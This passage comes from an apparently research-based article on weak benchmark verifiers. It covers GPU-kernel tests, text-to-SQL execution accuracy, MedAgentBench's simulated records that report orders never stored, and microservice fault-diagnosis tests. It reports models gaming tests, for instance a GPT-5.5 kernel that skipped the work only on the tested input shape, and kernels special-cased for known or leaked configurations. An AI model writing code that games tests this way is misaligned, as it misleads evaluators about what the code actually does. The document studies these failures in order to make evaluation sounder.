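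Wide filters can also remove sound tasks. Lange and colleagues excluded GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because its original code was inefficient, but Zhang and colleagues present a kernel for the same task as an example of real optimisation. The kernel makes one pass over the data where PyTorch makes seven. It was 8.5 times as fast on the standard inputs, and its results were correct on every kind of input they tried. KernelBench's second level is supposed to test this kind of combining, using sequences of operations. When Wiedemann and colleagues filtered the benchmark in a similar way to METR and Lange and colleagues, they kept 80 of the 100 single operations but only 31 of the 100 sequences.

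Treating the two faults differently would make more sense. If a task has a constant output, the testers need to change its data or remove it. If the only problem is that the original code is slow, they can keep the task and compare the kernel with something faster.

### New values and new shapes

Even when the correct output varies, an agent may be able to pass without doing the work, because the random inputs may share a property it can exploit. KernelBench's ReLU task drew all its inputs from between 0 and 1. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the correct output was always identical to the input. Zhu and colleagues warned about the opposite case, a test whose inputs are all negative, for which ReLU always returns zero.

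OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took advantage of this with a kernel that returned the input untouched if it had exactly the shape used in the test, and ran a proper ReLU otherwise. Zhang and colleagues recorded a speedup of 374 times. The hardware check would have exposed the shortcut. The input contains 1.6 billion numbers of four bytes each, and reading and writing them all takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 they used. A kernel that did the work could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch's own version only if PyTorch took at least a second.

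Zhang and colleagues now test each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel that fails on any of the four sets counts as wrong. Multiplying by −1 caught the most failures. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of the seven models they tested had a kernel that passed the standard test but failed the new one.

GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88 under the full protocol, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The new inputs caused only part of this drop. Zhang and colleagues also made the baseline fairer by letting PyTorch use TF32, a mode that makes matrix multiplication much faster but slightly less precise. On single operations, the new inputs lowered the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. On sequences of operations, the fairer baseline lowered it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs lowered it by another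 0.03.

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, also varied the shapes of the inputs. The experiment used 15 correct kernels and nine with deliberate mistakes of a kind that language models are known to make. All nine faulty kernels passed a test with one fixed shape. A test with varied shapes, a more precise reference and separate tolerances for each operation rejected all nine but passed all 15 correct kernels. After Sarkar added one more correct kernel and one more faulty one, the verdicts were the same on five types of GPU.

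One of the faulty kernels computed a softmax. GPUs process a row in blocks and pad the last block if the row doesn't fill it. For a softmax, the padding should be minus infinity, because e^(−∞) is 0 and adds nothing to the sum. This kernel padded with 0, so each padded position added e^0, or 1, to the sum. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, each output is 1/4 instead of 1/3. A row of 256 numbers fills its blocks exactly, so the mistake has no effect. The kernel passed all ten tests with regular sizes but failed six of ten with irregular ones.

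Another faulty kernel shows that ordinary random inputs can hide a mistake. RMSNorm divides a row by the square root of its mean square, but the kernel left out the square root. A long row of standard normal numbers has a mean square close to 1, so the output is almost the same with or without the root. If the tester multiplies the inputs by 3, the mean square is about 9, and the kernel divides by about 9 instead of about 3.

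Sarkar planted the mistakes, so the experiment can't show how often models make them. Some also seem too obvious to pass KernelBench's checks. One kernel left out a factor of 0.5 in GELU, which doubles every output. For an input of 1, the result is 1.68 instead of 0.84, so a check with a tolerance of 0.01 would reject it.

Both methods are needed, because changing only the values would miss the padding mistake. Changing only the shapes would not have caught GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which actually computed the ReLU on every shape except the one in the test.

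### Kernels tuned to the test

A kernel can also be correct everywhere but fast only on the configurations used to test it. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, looked for this in 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. Three models rewrote kernels over many rounds, and the system kept a new version only if it scored better on a known set of configurations, such as grid sizes. Gallego then ran each final kernel once on a configuration the search had not used.

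In 53 runs, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the original on the known configurations. In 16 of these runs (30%), the gain did not carry over to a new configuration. Nine of the 16 kernels treated the known configurations specially. For instance, GPT-5.5's Fourier transform used a fast method for specific sizes and a very slow one for all others. It ran at 2.95 times the original's speed in the test but only 0.23 times on the new size. Two other kernels gave wrong answers on the new configuration, and three relied on statistical patterns in the known data. The last two cases did not reflect a flaw in the kernel, because the original was already running close to the hardware limit and left nothing to gain. Without these two, the rate is 26%.

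Nobody had asked the models to game the test. Keeping whichever version scored best was enough to favour kernels that did.

A held-out configuration is useful only if the agent can't guess it. In three tasks the instructions revealed it by mistake, and four kernels contained special code for it, all of which passed. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the runs, this special code disappeared. In one task GPT-5.5's speedup on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68. Gallego therefore recommends holding out something that an agent can't list in advance, such as the data's distribution. In a task that sorts numbers into buckets, the known inputs were spread evenly and the held-out ones were concentrated in a few buckets. The speedup of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 8.36 to 1.18.

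Zhang and colleagues disagree with part of this approach. They deliberately keep the shapes fixed, because engineers often write a kernel for one particular shape and consider that good practice. Someone who always runs the same model on inputs of the same size loses nothing if the kernel is slow on other sizes. But Gallego explicitly asked for kernels that work for general parameters, so a neglected slow path was a failure there. Lange and colleagues found that some kernels stay fast on unfamiliar shapes. Their kernels for two simple operations lost speed on such shapes, but a kernel for a larger block of a neural network kept its advantage.

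### How much of a real system these kernels can speed up

Even a sound kernel test measures only one operation or network at a time. METR pointed out that every KernelBench task runs on a single GPU and starts from plain PyTorch, whereas large AI companies start from highly optimised code. METR added 14 tasks based on more recent models such as DeepSeek-V3.

Agarwal and colleagues asked how much time a good kernel would save in a complete system. If operation *i* takes up a share *s*<sub>*i*</sub> of the running time and a new kernel makes it *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> times as fast, the total saving is

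Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub> (1 − 1/*σ*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Kernel benchmarks measure *σ* but not *s*. To find *s*, Agarwal and colleagues recorded where seven workloads spent their time. They assumed that generated kernels could not improve on Nvidia's code for matrix multiplication and convolution, or on FlashAttention, an expert-written kernel for the attention step in language models. The table shows the share of time spent on the remaining operations, which a generated kernel might speed up.

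| Workload | Time within reach of generated kernels | Projected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with 70 billion parameters, in use | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Language model with 14 billion parameters, in use | 16.8% | 2.5% |
| Recommender system, in training | 41.9% | 6.2% |
| Recommender system, in use | 58.2% | 8.6% |

The projections take into account that most attempts don't beat the existing code. On 12 recommender tasks, the model produced a faster kernel in 41.7% of cases, with a median speedup of 1.55. For the recommender system in use, the projected saving is therefore 0.582 × 0.417 × (1 − 1/1.55), or about 8.6%. The figures for language models appear to use the same success rate. The saving for the larger language model would be only about 0.7% if calculated from the KernelBench results, where 22 of 56 kernels were faster and the median speedup was 1.235.

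These low figures depend on the assumption that nobody can beat Nvidia's matrix multiplication. Wiedemann and colleagues mention a system, CUDA-L2, that beat one of Nvidia's libraries by 11% on 16-bit matrices. Four matrix multiplication kernels took up 82.8% of the larger language model's time. The same gain on those kernels would save about 8% of that model's time, far more than the projected savings from all the other operations combined.

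Speeding up an operation that takes a small share of the running time can still be worth the effort. Wiedemann and colleagues' system made one operation in a small Llama model 7.9 times as fast on an Intel GPU, which cut the time for a full pass through the model by 8%.

Agent-written kernels can also fail when combined. *FastKernels* (2026) compared agents' kernels with those already used in production. For larger modules, the agents produced 71 kernels that were correct and faster than the production version. Of these, 26 gave wrong results when agents had also written the smaller components inside the modules.

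A model may also pass a task without writing the fast code itself. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 produced correct solutions for 23 operations, but only 10 of those solutions spent most of their running time in code written in the language the task called for. Models often called ready-made kernels instead.

Some newer benchmarks are based on real systems rather than a designer's guesses. Zhang and colleagues mention ISO-Bench, which tests coding agents on real workloads from vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. Production traces, which are logs of what users ask of such systems, can also help determine whether a kernel tuned to one shape is good enough, because they record which shapes occur and how often.

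## Database questions where wrong queries return the right rows

A text-to-SQL system uses a language model to turn a plain-English question into a query in SQL, a language for looking things up in database tables. As with KernelBench, a wrong program can pass the usual test of these systems by producing the right output on the test data. KernelBench tries five random inputs per task, while most text-to-SQL tests run each query on only one fixed database.

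### How execution accuracy works

For each question, a benchmark supplies a database and a reference query that a person has written. The verifier runs the model's query *P* and the reference query *Q* on the test database *D*, and passes the model if the results match:

*P*(*D*) = *Q*(*D*)

Execution accuracy is the share of questions that a model passes in this way. The verifier compares the queries' results instead of their text because two correct queries can look very different. For example, one query can find the latest date in a column by taking the maximum, and another can sort the dates from newest to oldest and take the first.

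BIRD, a widely used benchmark, has about 1,500 public questions on 11 databases. One question is how many cities are in Orange County, Virginia. The reference query counts the rows that list a city, which gives the right answer only because no city in that county appears twice. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same query fails for Loudoun County, where 36 rows list only 16 different cities.

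### An example with five rows

Suppose the test database contains a single table, called employees.

| Name | Department | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Engineering | $72,000 |
| Ben | Engineering | $65,000 |
| Chloe | Sales | $58,000 |
| Dev | Sales | $61,000 |
| Ella | Support | $54,000 |

The question is which engineers earn more than $50,000, and the reference query is:

`SELECT name FROM employees WHERE department = 'Engineering' AND salary > 50000`

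The correct query returns Ana and Ben. Suppose a model leaves out the salary condition, a mistake that *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses to show how execution accuracy goes wrong. The model's query lists all the engineers, who are also Ana and Ben, so it passes.

Another question might be who earns less than $50,000. Nobody does, so the correct query returns nothing. An unrelated query, for everyone in the legal department, also returns nothing, because the company has no lawyers. The verifier compares the two empty results and passes the wrong query. Zeng and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem when the test data is sparse, because many different wrong queries then return nothing.

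Adding one row to the table exposes both mistakes. If the row is for Farid, an engineer who earns $42,000, the query without a salary condition wrongly includes him. Farid is also now the correct answer to the question about low salaries, but the query about the legal department still returns nothing.

### The mutation score

Designers can look for such gaps before they test any model. They take the reference query, make wrong variants of it on purpose, and count how many of them the test data exposes. Software engineers call this mutation testing. Each variant is a mutant, and the data "kills" a mutant if its result differs from that of the reference query. The mutation score is

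mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant is a variant of a query that is written differently but has the same meaning. If salaries are in whole dollars, for example, "at least $50,001" means the same as "more than $50,000", so no data can distinguish the two queries.

The table shows six variants of the query about engineers, none of them equivalent to it.

| Variant | Original five rows | With Farid added |
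|---|---|---|
| No salary condition | Passes | Killed |
| No department condition | Killed | Killed |
| At least $50,000 | Passes | Passes |
| Less than $50,000 | Killed | Killed |
| Sales instead of Engineering | Killed | Killed |
| More than $60,000 | Passes | Passes |

The original data has a mutation score of 3/6, and adding Farid raises it to 4/6. An engineer who earns exactly $50,000 would have been a better choice than Farid for this question, because that row kills both the variant without a salary condition and the one that uses "at least", which brings the score to 5/6. Adding another engineer who earns $55,000 kills the last variant.

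No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, so someone has to inspect the surviving mutants. If the designers skip this step and divide the number of killed mutants by the total number of mutants, the result is a lower bound on the true score.

### Distilled test suites

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, applied this method to text-to-SQL benchmarks. For the 1,034 development questions in the Spider benchmark, they made an average of 94 variants of each reference query. A variant might have a different number, comparison sign or column, or lack a condition. On Spider's own databases, 5% of the variants returned the same result as the reference query.

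To catch the rest, Zhong and colleagues filled 1,000 databases per schema (the layout of tables and columns) with random values. Random numbers alone would rarely land on a boundary that matters, so the generator also inserted values from the reference query and close neighbours of them. For a query about people aged 34 or over, the tables would include people aged 34 and 35. The program went through the databases in order and kept one only if it distinguished the reference query from a variant that all the earlier databases had missed. The databases it kept form a distilled test suite, with an average of 42 per question. Together, the random databases distinguished over 99% of the variants from the reference query.

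Zhong and colleagues used these suites to retest 21 text-to-SQL systems. Accuracy was 6.5 percentage points lower on average than on the original databases, and 11 points lower on the hardest questions. The overall ranking of the systems hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the old and new rankings, where 1 means an identical order. On the hardest questions, the correlation was 0.82.

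Databases with a high mutation score can still miss mistakes that models make. Spider's databases caught 95% of the deliberate mistakes but seem to have caught a smaller share of the mistakes that models made. If a system answers 60% of the questions correctly, 6.5 points is about one in six of its wrong queries.

The retest also suggests that the contents of a test database matter more than the number of databases. Zhong and colleagues found that a single database from their generator would have produced the same verdicts on the 21 systems as the whole suite. They still recommend the full suite, because no single database distinguishes every variant from the correct query.

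Randomly generated databases can fail to distinguish two queries that differ only in rare cases. One reference query counts the dogs that are younger than average, and a variant counts those no older than average. Their results differ only if some dog's age is exactly the average, which didn't happen in any of the random databases.

### SpotIt searches for a database that separates two queries

*SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, October 2025) replaced random data with a formal search. Its program treats the values in a small database as unknowns and expresses each query's result in terms of them. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions, then looks for values that make the two queries' results differ. Suppose one query selects whole numbers greater than 1 and another selects those greater than 2. If the table has one row with the unknown value *x*, the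 results differ only when *x* > 1 and *x* ≤ 2, so the solver returns *x* = 2.

SpotIt starts with one row per table and goes up to five. When the solver finds a database on which the two queries return different results, SpotIt runs both in a real database engine to confirm the difference. If the search finishes without finding one, the queries return the same results on every database of that size, which random testing cannot establish. Small databases are usually enough. For one system, allowing more than three rows per table exposed few additional differences.

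Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to ten systems on BIRD, checking only queries that had passed the official test. They also tried each database SpotIt found for one system on all the others. Accuracy fell by 10 to 14 percentage points. The table shows the six systems with the highest official scores.

| System | Official accuracy | Official rank | Accuracy with SpotIt | Rank with SpotIt |
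|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.3% | 1 | 57.8% | 4 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% | 2 | 59.1% | 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% | 3 | 55.0% | 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% | 4 | 59.0% | 2 |
| CSC-SQL (7B) | 69.2% | 5 | 58.0% | 3 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.7% | 6 | 55.8% | 5 |

The official leader lost 207 of its passes, nearly one in five. The top six systems had been less than four points apart, so modest differences in how much each one lost reordered them. The systems ranked seventh to tenth kept their places. *SynSQL* (2026) reports a smaller effect. It requires queries to match on a generated database as well as the original one, which lowered accuracy on BIRD by a relative 6–9%, or about 4 to 6 points for a system that had scored 70%. The rankings stayed largely the same.

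SpotIt can miss differences because it can't translate every query. On BIRD it could handle 94–97% of the pairs, and the rest still counted as passes. On 135 questions from Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark, it lowered GPT-5's measured accuracy from 42.2% to 36.3%, but it could check only about half of the queries that had passed.

### Databases that a model imagines

A language model can also look for a separating database without a solver. It makes up a small database, works out what each query would return without running either one, and rejects the new query if the results differ.

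*The Stochastic Shift* (Alrashed, Özcan and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test of this method using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The queries contained AI functions, such as one that has a model judge whether a photo shows a red car. The published rates correspond to only 51 queries, 37 correct and 14 flawed. Thirty-six were written for Google's BigQuery and 15 for the academic system ThalamusDB.

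The method caught all 14 flawed queries. One of them lacked the keyword DISTINCT, which removes duplicates, and had passed the execution test because the real data contained none. Gemini generated a hypothetical table with duplicates, which exposed the mistake. But the method also rejected 12 of the 37 correct queries, or 32%. Catching all 14 flawed queries is also weak evidence of reliability, because a method that misses one flawed query in ten would still catch all 14 about 23% of the time.

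Execution accuracy did even worse on the correct queries, accepting only 12 of the 37. This was partly because the AI functions can return slightly different results for two reasonable wordings of the same instruction. For example, one query counted 9 positive film reviews and an equally valid one counted 11.

A larger experiment gave less encouraging results. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write small databases and the answers it expected, then ran each query on them in a real engine. This method accepted 59.5% of the wrong queries and rejected 16.9% of the correct ones. The task was harder because there was no reference query. The "wrong" and "correct" labels came from execution accuracy, so some were mistaken.

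### Sometimes the reference query is wrong

When a model's query and the reference query return different results, the benchmark may be at fault. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues checked 90 of the reference queries that their method had rejected and found that 63 were either wrong or paired with an ambiguous question.

Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the differences that SpotIt had found for the official leader, CSC-SQL (32B). The reference query was wrong in 64% of them, the model's query was wrong in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. If the sample is typical, the model's mistakes explain only about 3.5 of the 13.5 points it lost. The lower score is therefore a better measure of agreement with BIRD's reference queries than of how often the model is right.

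One BIRD question asks for the birthday of the youngest patient with an abnormal result in a certain blood test. The values "-" and "+-" are both normal, so the query should exclude both. The reference query uses the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, but SQL treats the lone '+-' as false, so the query excludes only "-". On BIRD's data it still returns the same birthday as a correct query. All ten systems wrote queries that differed from the reference, and SpotIt would have marked all ten as wrong.

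Agreement among systems was a good warning sign that the question or its reference query was faulty. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but failed SpotIt. The reference query was wrong in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in three, and the models were wrong in only two.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, corrected 48 of them, and retested 16 systems. Twelve scored higher than before, including CHESS, which rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Some systems moved by as many as nine places, although with only 100 questions a few answers can move a system several places.

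In six of the 100 cases, correcting the text was not enough, because wrong queries still returned the right rows. One question was which driver had the slowest third lap in any French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and the original reference query sorted them alphabetically, which ranks an 11-minute lap as faster than a two-minute one. The query still returned the right driver from the existing data, so Jin and colleagues exposed the mistake by adding an invented driver with an 11-minute third lap.

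### Separating databases that would never occur

Some of the databases that SpotIt finds are very unlikely in practice. For one BIRD question about the average playing speed of a football team, the model's query divided the total by the number of recorded speeds, while the reference query divided it by the number of rows. The results differ only if a speed is missing, and no speeds are missing in BIRD's data. SpotIt got different results from the two queries by generating a team with one missing speed and one speed of −2.

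*SpotIt+* (Tremante, He and colleagues, 2026) made the search more realistic. Its program looks for regularities in the test database, such as columns with no missing values or only a few possible values. A language model then judges which of these are likely to hold in other data, and the solver can use only data that fits them. With these limits, the average drop in accuracy across the same ten systems shrank from 10.4 to 7.4 points, so most of the original drop did not depend on data that broke them. The official leader fell only to second place.

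Copying every regularity from the test database would bring back the original problem. Another BIRD question concerns districts where the average income is above $8,000 but no more than $9,000. The model's query correctly excluded districts at exactly $8,000, but the reference query included them. Incomes in the test database start at 8,110, so the two queries gave the same result. The solver could not find the difference when it was limited to the observed range. When the language model allowed a wider range, the solver found a database with a district at exactly $8,000.

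How strict a test should be depends partly on its purpose. Zeng and colleagues argue that a business may lose more by rejecting a useful query than by accepting one whose flaw never shows up in its data. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets testers choose their assumptions. In its example, one query counts a county's schools by name and another counts them by identification number. On a table of three schools, one of them unnamed, the first returns two and the second returns three. If the tester specifies that every school must have a name, the queries count as equivalent. That assumption is reasonable if the real database enforces the rule, but riskier if the names just happen to be complete today.

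## A simulated medical record that reports success for changes it never makes

Many agents have to change databases as well as read them, unlike text-to-SQL systems, which only read them. A simulated tool can mislead such an agent by reporting a change that never took place. This happens in MedAgentBench, which Stanford researchers released in 2025 to test agents on work with a hospital's patient records. It has 300 tasks written by physicians and a server with about 785,000 entries on 100 anonymised patients. The server follows FHIR, a standard for exchanging medical records. An agent can look something up with a GET request or add something, such as an order for a test, with a POST request, but only the GET requests reach the server.

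### One referral from request to grade

Suppose an agent has to refer a patient to an orthopaedic surgeon. It looks up the patient and writes a POST request containing the patient's number and the code for the referral. The benchmark's software checks only that the request is valid JSON, a common text format for structured data. It then replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully" but discards it without changing the patient's record.

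When the agent finishes, the verifier searches the transcript for that success message and checks the request that came before it. If the code and the other details in the request are right, the agent passes. Bellibatlu and colleagues read the verifier's code for the 150 tasks that can involve a write. For 60, the verifier relies on the transcript alone. For the other 90, it also looks at the patient's data, for example to see whether a lab result calls for an order, but it still takes the order itself from the transcript. It doesn't check whether the record changed in any of the 150 tasks, whereas τ-bench compares the final state of the database with a target.

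The designers chose this and explained why in their paper. If agents could change the records, the testers would need a clean copy for each task, and the server takes about 90 seconds to start.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, checked what the server stored. They ran two small open models on 50 of the tasks, 1,000 runs in total. The agents sent 189 orders for services such as referrals, but the server contained none of them afterwards.

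They also sent the same order directly to two addresses on the server. The server created the order at the correct address and returned an error at the other, more general one. MedAgentBench reports success in both cases. This doesn't seem to have inflated the scores, because none of the 251 passing runs used an address that the server would refuse. But agents that used the wrong address received a success message, so they had no reason to correct the mistake.

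The benchmark's patient data inflated scores much more clearly. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) found that a null agent passed 41.7% of the 600 tasks in the first two versions. As in τ-bench's refusal tasks, the right response was often to change nothing. In four types of task from the second version, 70–97% of the patients needed no action. When Mantravadi and colleagues trained a model on these tasks, it soon stopped passing any that required an order. They built a third version with fewer patients who needed no action, which cut the null agent's score to 8.9%. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on this version.

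### Turning a tool's description into a test

The audit by Bellibatlu and colleagues, published in September 2026, treats a tool's description as a contract that a program can check. For each tool, a person or a language model writes a list of clauses stating what must be true before a call, what the call should change or leave alone, and which arguments should affect the outcome. Most clauses cite the text they are based on.

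For example, the simulated phone company in τ²-bench has a tool that adds data to a customer's line. The tool's description lists the condition "Line status must be Active", so the corresponding clause requires the tool to return an error and change nothing if the line has any other status. To test this, the checker searched the fixtures for a line that wasn't active and found a suspended one. It saved a copy of the database, called the tool to add 40 gigabytes, and compared the database with the copy. The tool had added the data, billed the customer $80 and reported success. Someone had disabled the status check in the source code.

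This defect can make the verifier pass a solution that includes a purchase the tool's own description forbids. Bellibatlu and colleagues added two steps to the 1,120 reference solutions that use the tool, suspending the line before the purchase and reactivating it afterwards. The verifier passed all 1,120 altered solutions with the original tool and failed all of them once the tool was repaired. None of the original reference solutions adds data to a suspended line, however, so the experiment can't show how often real agents benefit from the defect.

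The main audit covered 34 tools in four benchmarks. Each benchmark had one kind of defect that contradicted text the agent can read.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tools audited | Example of the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Patient records | 3 | Reports orders that it never places |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 19 | Adds data to suspended phone lines |
| AgentDojo | Resisting malicious instructions hidden in data | 7 | Cannot make a recurring payment one-off, but reports that it did |
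| MM-ToolSandbox | Tasks with images | 5 | Ignores the requested sort order |

Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed every finding by reading the source code of a specific version of the benchmark. The automatic checker reproduced three of the four defects in the table, but it could not run on MedAgentBench, so they checked that defect by hand. They chose MedAgentBench and τ²-bench because they already knew of defects there, so the results don't show how common such defects are. They later checked all 25 AgentDojo tools that change something, and at least five did not work as described.

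The checker is better at confirming suspected defects than at finding new ones. When Bellibatlu and colleagues planted defects in real tools, the checker caught 11 and missed 33, mostly because none of its test calls triggered them.

### Documented, but not where the agent can read it

MedAgentBench's paper documents the missing writes, but the benchmark still has a defect under the audit's rule that designers must disclose a simplification to the agent. The agent sees only the instructions, which explain how to write a request, and the reply, which reports that the request was carried out. The defect is the false reply, not the decision to store nothing.

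The rule applies only to effects stated in the interface. In τ²-bench, the tool that changes a customer's flights does not update the flight database, and only a comment in the code mentions this. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't count this as a defect, because the agent is never told that the tool will update that database.

One reasonable defense of MedAgentBench is that its paper describes the checks as tests of the request's contents, so careful readers were not misled. An agent that writes one correct order and stops would also behave the same way on a real server. The false success message matters more for an agent that checks its work. If it searches for the referral it has just placed, it will find nothing and may well place it again, which will make it fail if the verifier expects exactly one order.

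As with the online shop's refund tool, an accurate message would satisfy the rule. The reply could state that the benchmark has recorded the order for grading but will not add it to the patient's record. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) already describes its MedAgentBench results as covering proposed orders, not completed ones.

But an accurate message would not test whether an agent can confirm that an order went through. That test requires a tool that stores the order. *PhysicianBench* (2026) takes this approach and checks the agent's actions against the resulting state of the record. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues suggest at least passing on the server's rejections to the agent, since a rejected request changes nothing and requires no reset. The benchmark would still have to send each request to find out whether the server rejects it, and then delete any orders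 the server accepts.

### Four checks for a simulated tool

An evaluator can test a simulated tool without running an agent. The table shows what four simple checks would find for the referral.

| Check | Real FHIR server | MedAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Place the referral, then search for it | Finds the referral | Finds nothing |
| Send it to the wrong address | Returns an error | Reports success |
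| Place it twice | Stores two referrals | Reports success twice and stores nothing |
| Compare the reply with the documentation | Gives the new record's address | Gives only a success message |

The first and most direct check is whether a change appears when the data is read back. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) states this condition as "a read returns the write". The evaluator should search with the agent's own tools as well as looking in the database, because the two can give different results. For example, AgentDojo's tool for cancelling a calendar event is supposed to remove the event from the calendar. It marks the event as cancelled in the database, but both of the tools that list events still show it. Some real systems take a while to show a change, so *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*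 (2026) allows a check to return "unknown" as well as true or false.

For the second check, an evaluator who sent only broken JSON would conclude that MedAgentBench's error handling works, because it rejects such requests. A better test is a well-formed request that breaks one of the service's rules. *SynthTools* (2025) gives the example of a flight-booking tool, which should issue a ticket if seats are left and otherwise report that there are none.

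The correct result of a repeated request depends on the service. According to HL7's documentation for its FHIR standard, a client can tell the server not to create a record if a matching one already exists. The server should then ignore the second request. Without that condition, two requests normally create two records. The evaluator should count the records as well as read the replies.

Repeating a call with one argument changed can also reveal whether the tool ignores that argument. This would expose the fault in AgentDojo's payment tool, which can switch a payment to recurring but not back. But an unchanged result doesn't always mean a fault. Bellibatlu and colleagues' checker wrongly flagged a hotel-booking tool because the checker had tried the same date in two formats.

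Documentation is a good source of expected results, but it leaves room for variation. For example, HL7 distinguishes errors for unreadable requests from errors for requests that break a business rule, but doesn't expect every server to apply the distinction strictly. Recordings of the real service are more precise. In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other services and compared their replies with 169 recorded examples from real accounts. They found and fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug.

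Few simulations cover a whole service, so their designers also need to list what is missing. *MultiVerse* (2026) does this for each of its services. Its version of Google Docs, for instance, supports 5 of the real service's 40 kinds of edit request.

### What a tool that never fails leaves untested

If every well-formed request succeeds, a test can't show whether an agent notices errors, retries sensibly or confirms that its changes were saved. These abilities vary a lot, even among agents that can do the task when nothing goes wrong. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapted MedAgentBench's tasks to a server that stores writes, then introduced faults such as temporary errors, outdated results and data about the wrong patient. It tested nine configurations of small open models. The configurations failed in 32–68% of runs with an introduced fault, counting only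 tasks that the same configuration had completed without one.

Retrying can create a duplicate order if the first attempt worked. In 60 runs per configuration, the server saved the agent's order but replied that the outcome was unknown. In another 60, it gave the same reply without saving anything. The right response is to look for the order and send it again only if it is missing. With Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, a policy of simply retrying created duplicates in 51 of the 60 runs where the server had saved the order. The same model without that policy created five.

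Telling agents to confirm their work did not reliably help. Zhan and colleagues gave some agents a checklist for verifying results and uncertain writes. The success rate under faults rose from 49.0% to 59.9% for Ministral-3-8B, but fell slightly for Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-20B. MedGuard, a program that carries out such checks automatically, raised the success rates of all three models to between 71.8% and 92.2%.

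MedGuard also shows the limits of reading back, because it relies on a saved order being visible immediately. When Zhan and colleagues made saved orders appear after a delay, all four models they tested with MedGuard failed all 60 runs, presumably because MedGuard found no order and sent another.

A simulated tool that returns the same vague error for everything could also make an agent look worse than it would with the real service. When MedGuard replaced the server's detailed error messages with a general one on one set of tasks, Qwen3.5-9B kept repeating invalid requests. Its passes fell from 125 to 69 out of 138, even without injected faults. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) avoids this problem by using real files, databases and shell commands, so many of the errors come from the operating system.

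## Fault-diagnosis tests where the broken service is the obvious one

Large websites usually run as dozens or hundreds of small programs called microservices, each with its own job, such as storing shopping carts or taking payments. When one breaks, the services that depend on it often fail too, and engineers have to find where the failure started, which is called root cause analysis. Researchers test automatic methods, and more recently AI agents, by deliberately breaking a service and asking which one broke. In many of these tests, the broken service is also the one whose measurements change the most, so simply picking the most abnormal service can work about as well as far more sophisticated methods.

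### How the fault gets into the data

*RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a failure as a service's inability to do its job and a fault as the underlying cause, such as a memory leak. To find the fault, a method can use three kinds of records, which engineers call telemetry. Metrics are numbers measured at regular intervals, such as each service's processor use. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run. Traces follow single requests from service to service and show how long each step took.

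RCAEval contains 735 failures from two demonstration shops and a ticket-booking site. Pham and colleagues recorded each system running normally under simulated traffic, then injected a fault into one service and kept recording. To overload a processor, they ran the program stress-ng inside the service's container, the sealed-off environment it runs in. They also delayed or dropped network traffic, and in 90 cases they put a bug into the source code.

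Suppose a shop's cart service normally uses 12% of a processor, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The frontend, which calls the cart, normally answers in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 20. An overload pushes the cart's processor use to 90%. The cart slows down, so the frontend now takes 320 milliseconds. A common way to compare such changes is to divide each one by the usual variation:

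*z* = (mean during the fault − mean before) / standard deviation before

This gives (90 − 12) / 2 = 39 for the cart and (320 − 200) / 20 = 6 for the frontend, so the cart ranks first by a wide margin.

The stress program runs inside the cart's container, so its processor use counts as the cart's. The metric therefore measures the injected fault directly, while the other services show only its effects. Many real faults look different. For example, if someone gave the frontend a wrong address for the cart, the cart would sit idle while the frontend filled its log with errors.

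### A rule that counts alerts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimpleRCA, a method that imitates an engineer's first look at an incident. For each metric, it sets a threshold from the normal period, such as three standard deviations above the mean, and raises an alert if the current value is higher. It also raises an alert if a service's slowest requests take much longer than usual (for example, three times as long), or if too many log lines contain words such as ERROR, FAIL or EXCEPTION. It then names the service with the most alerts as the root cause, without using any information about which services depend on which.

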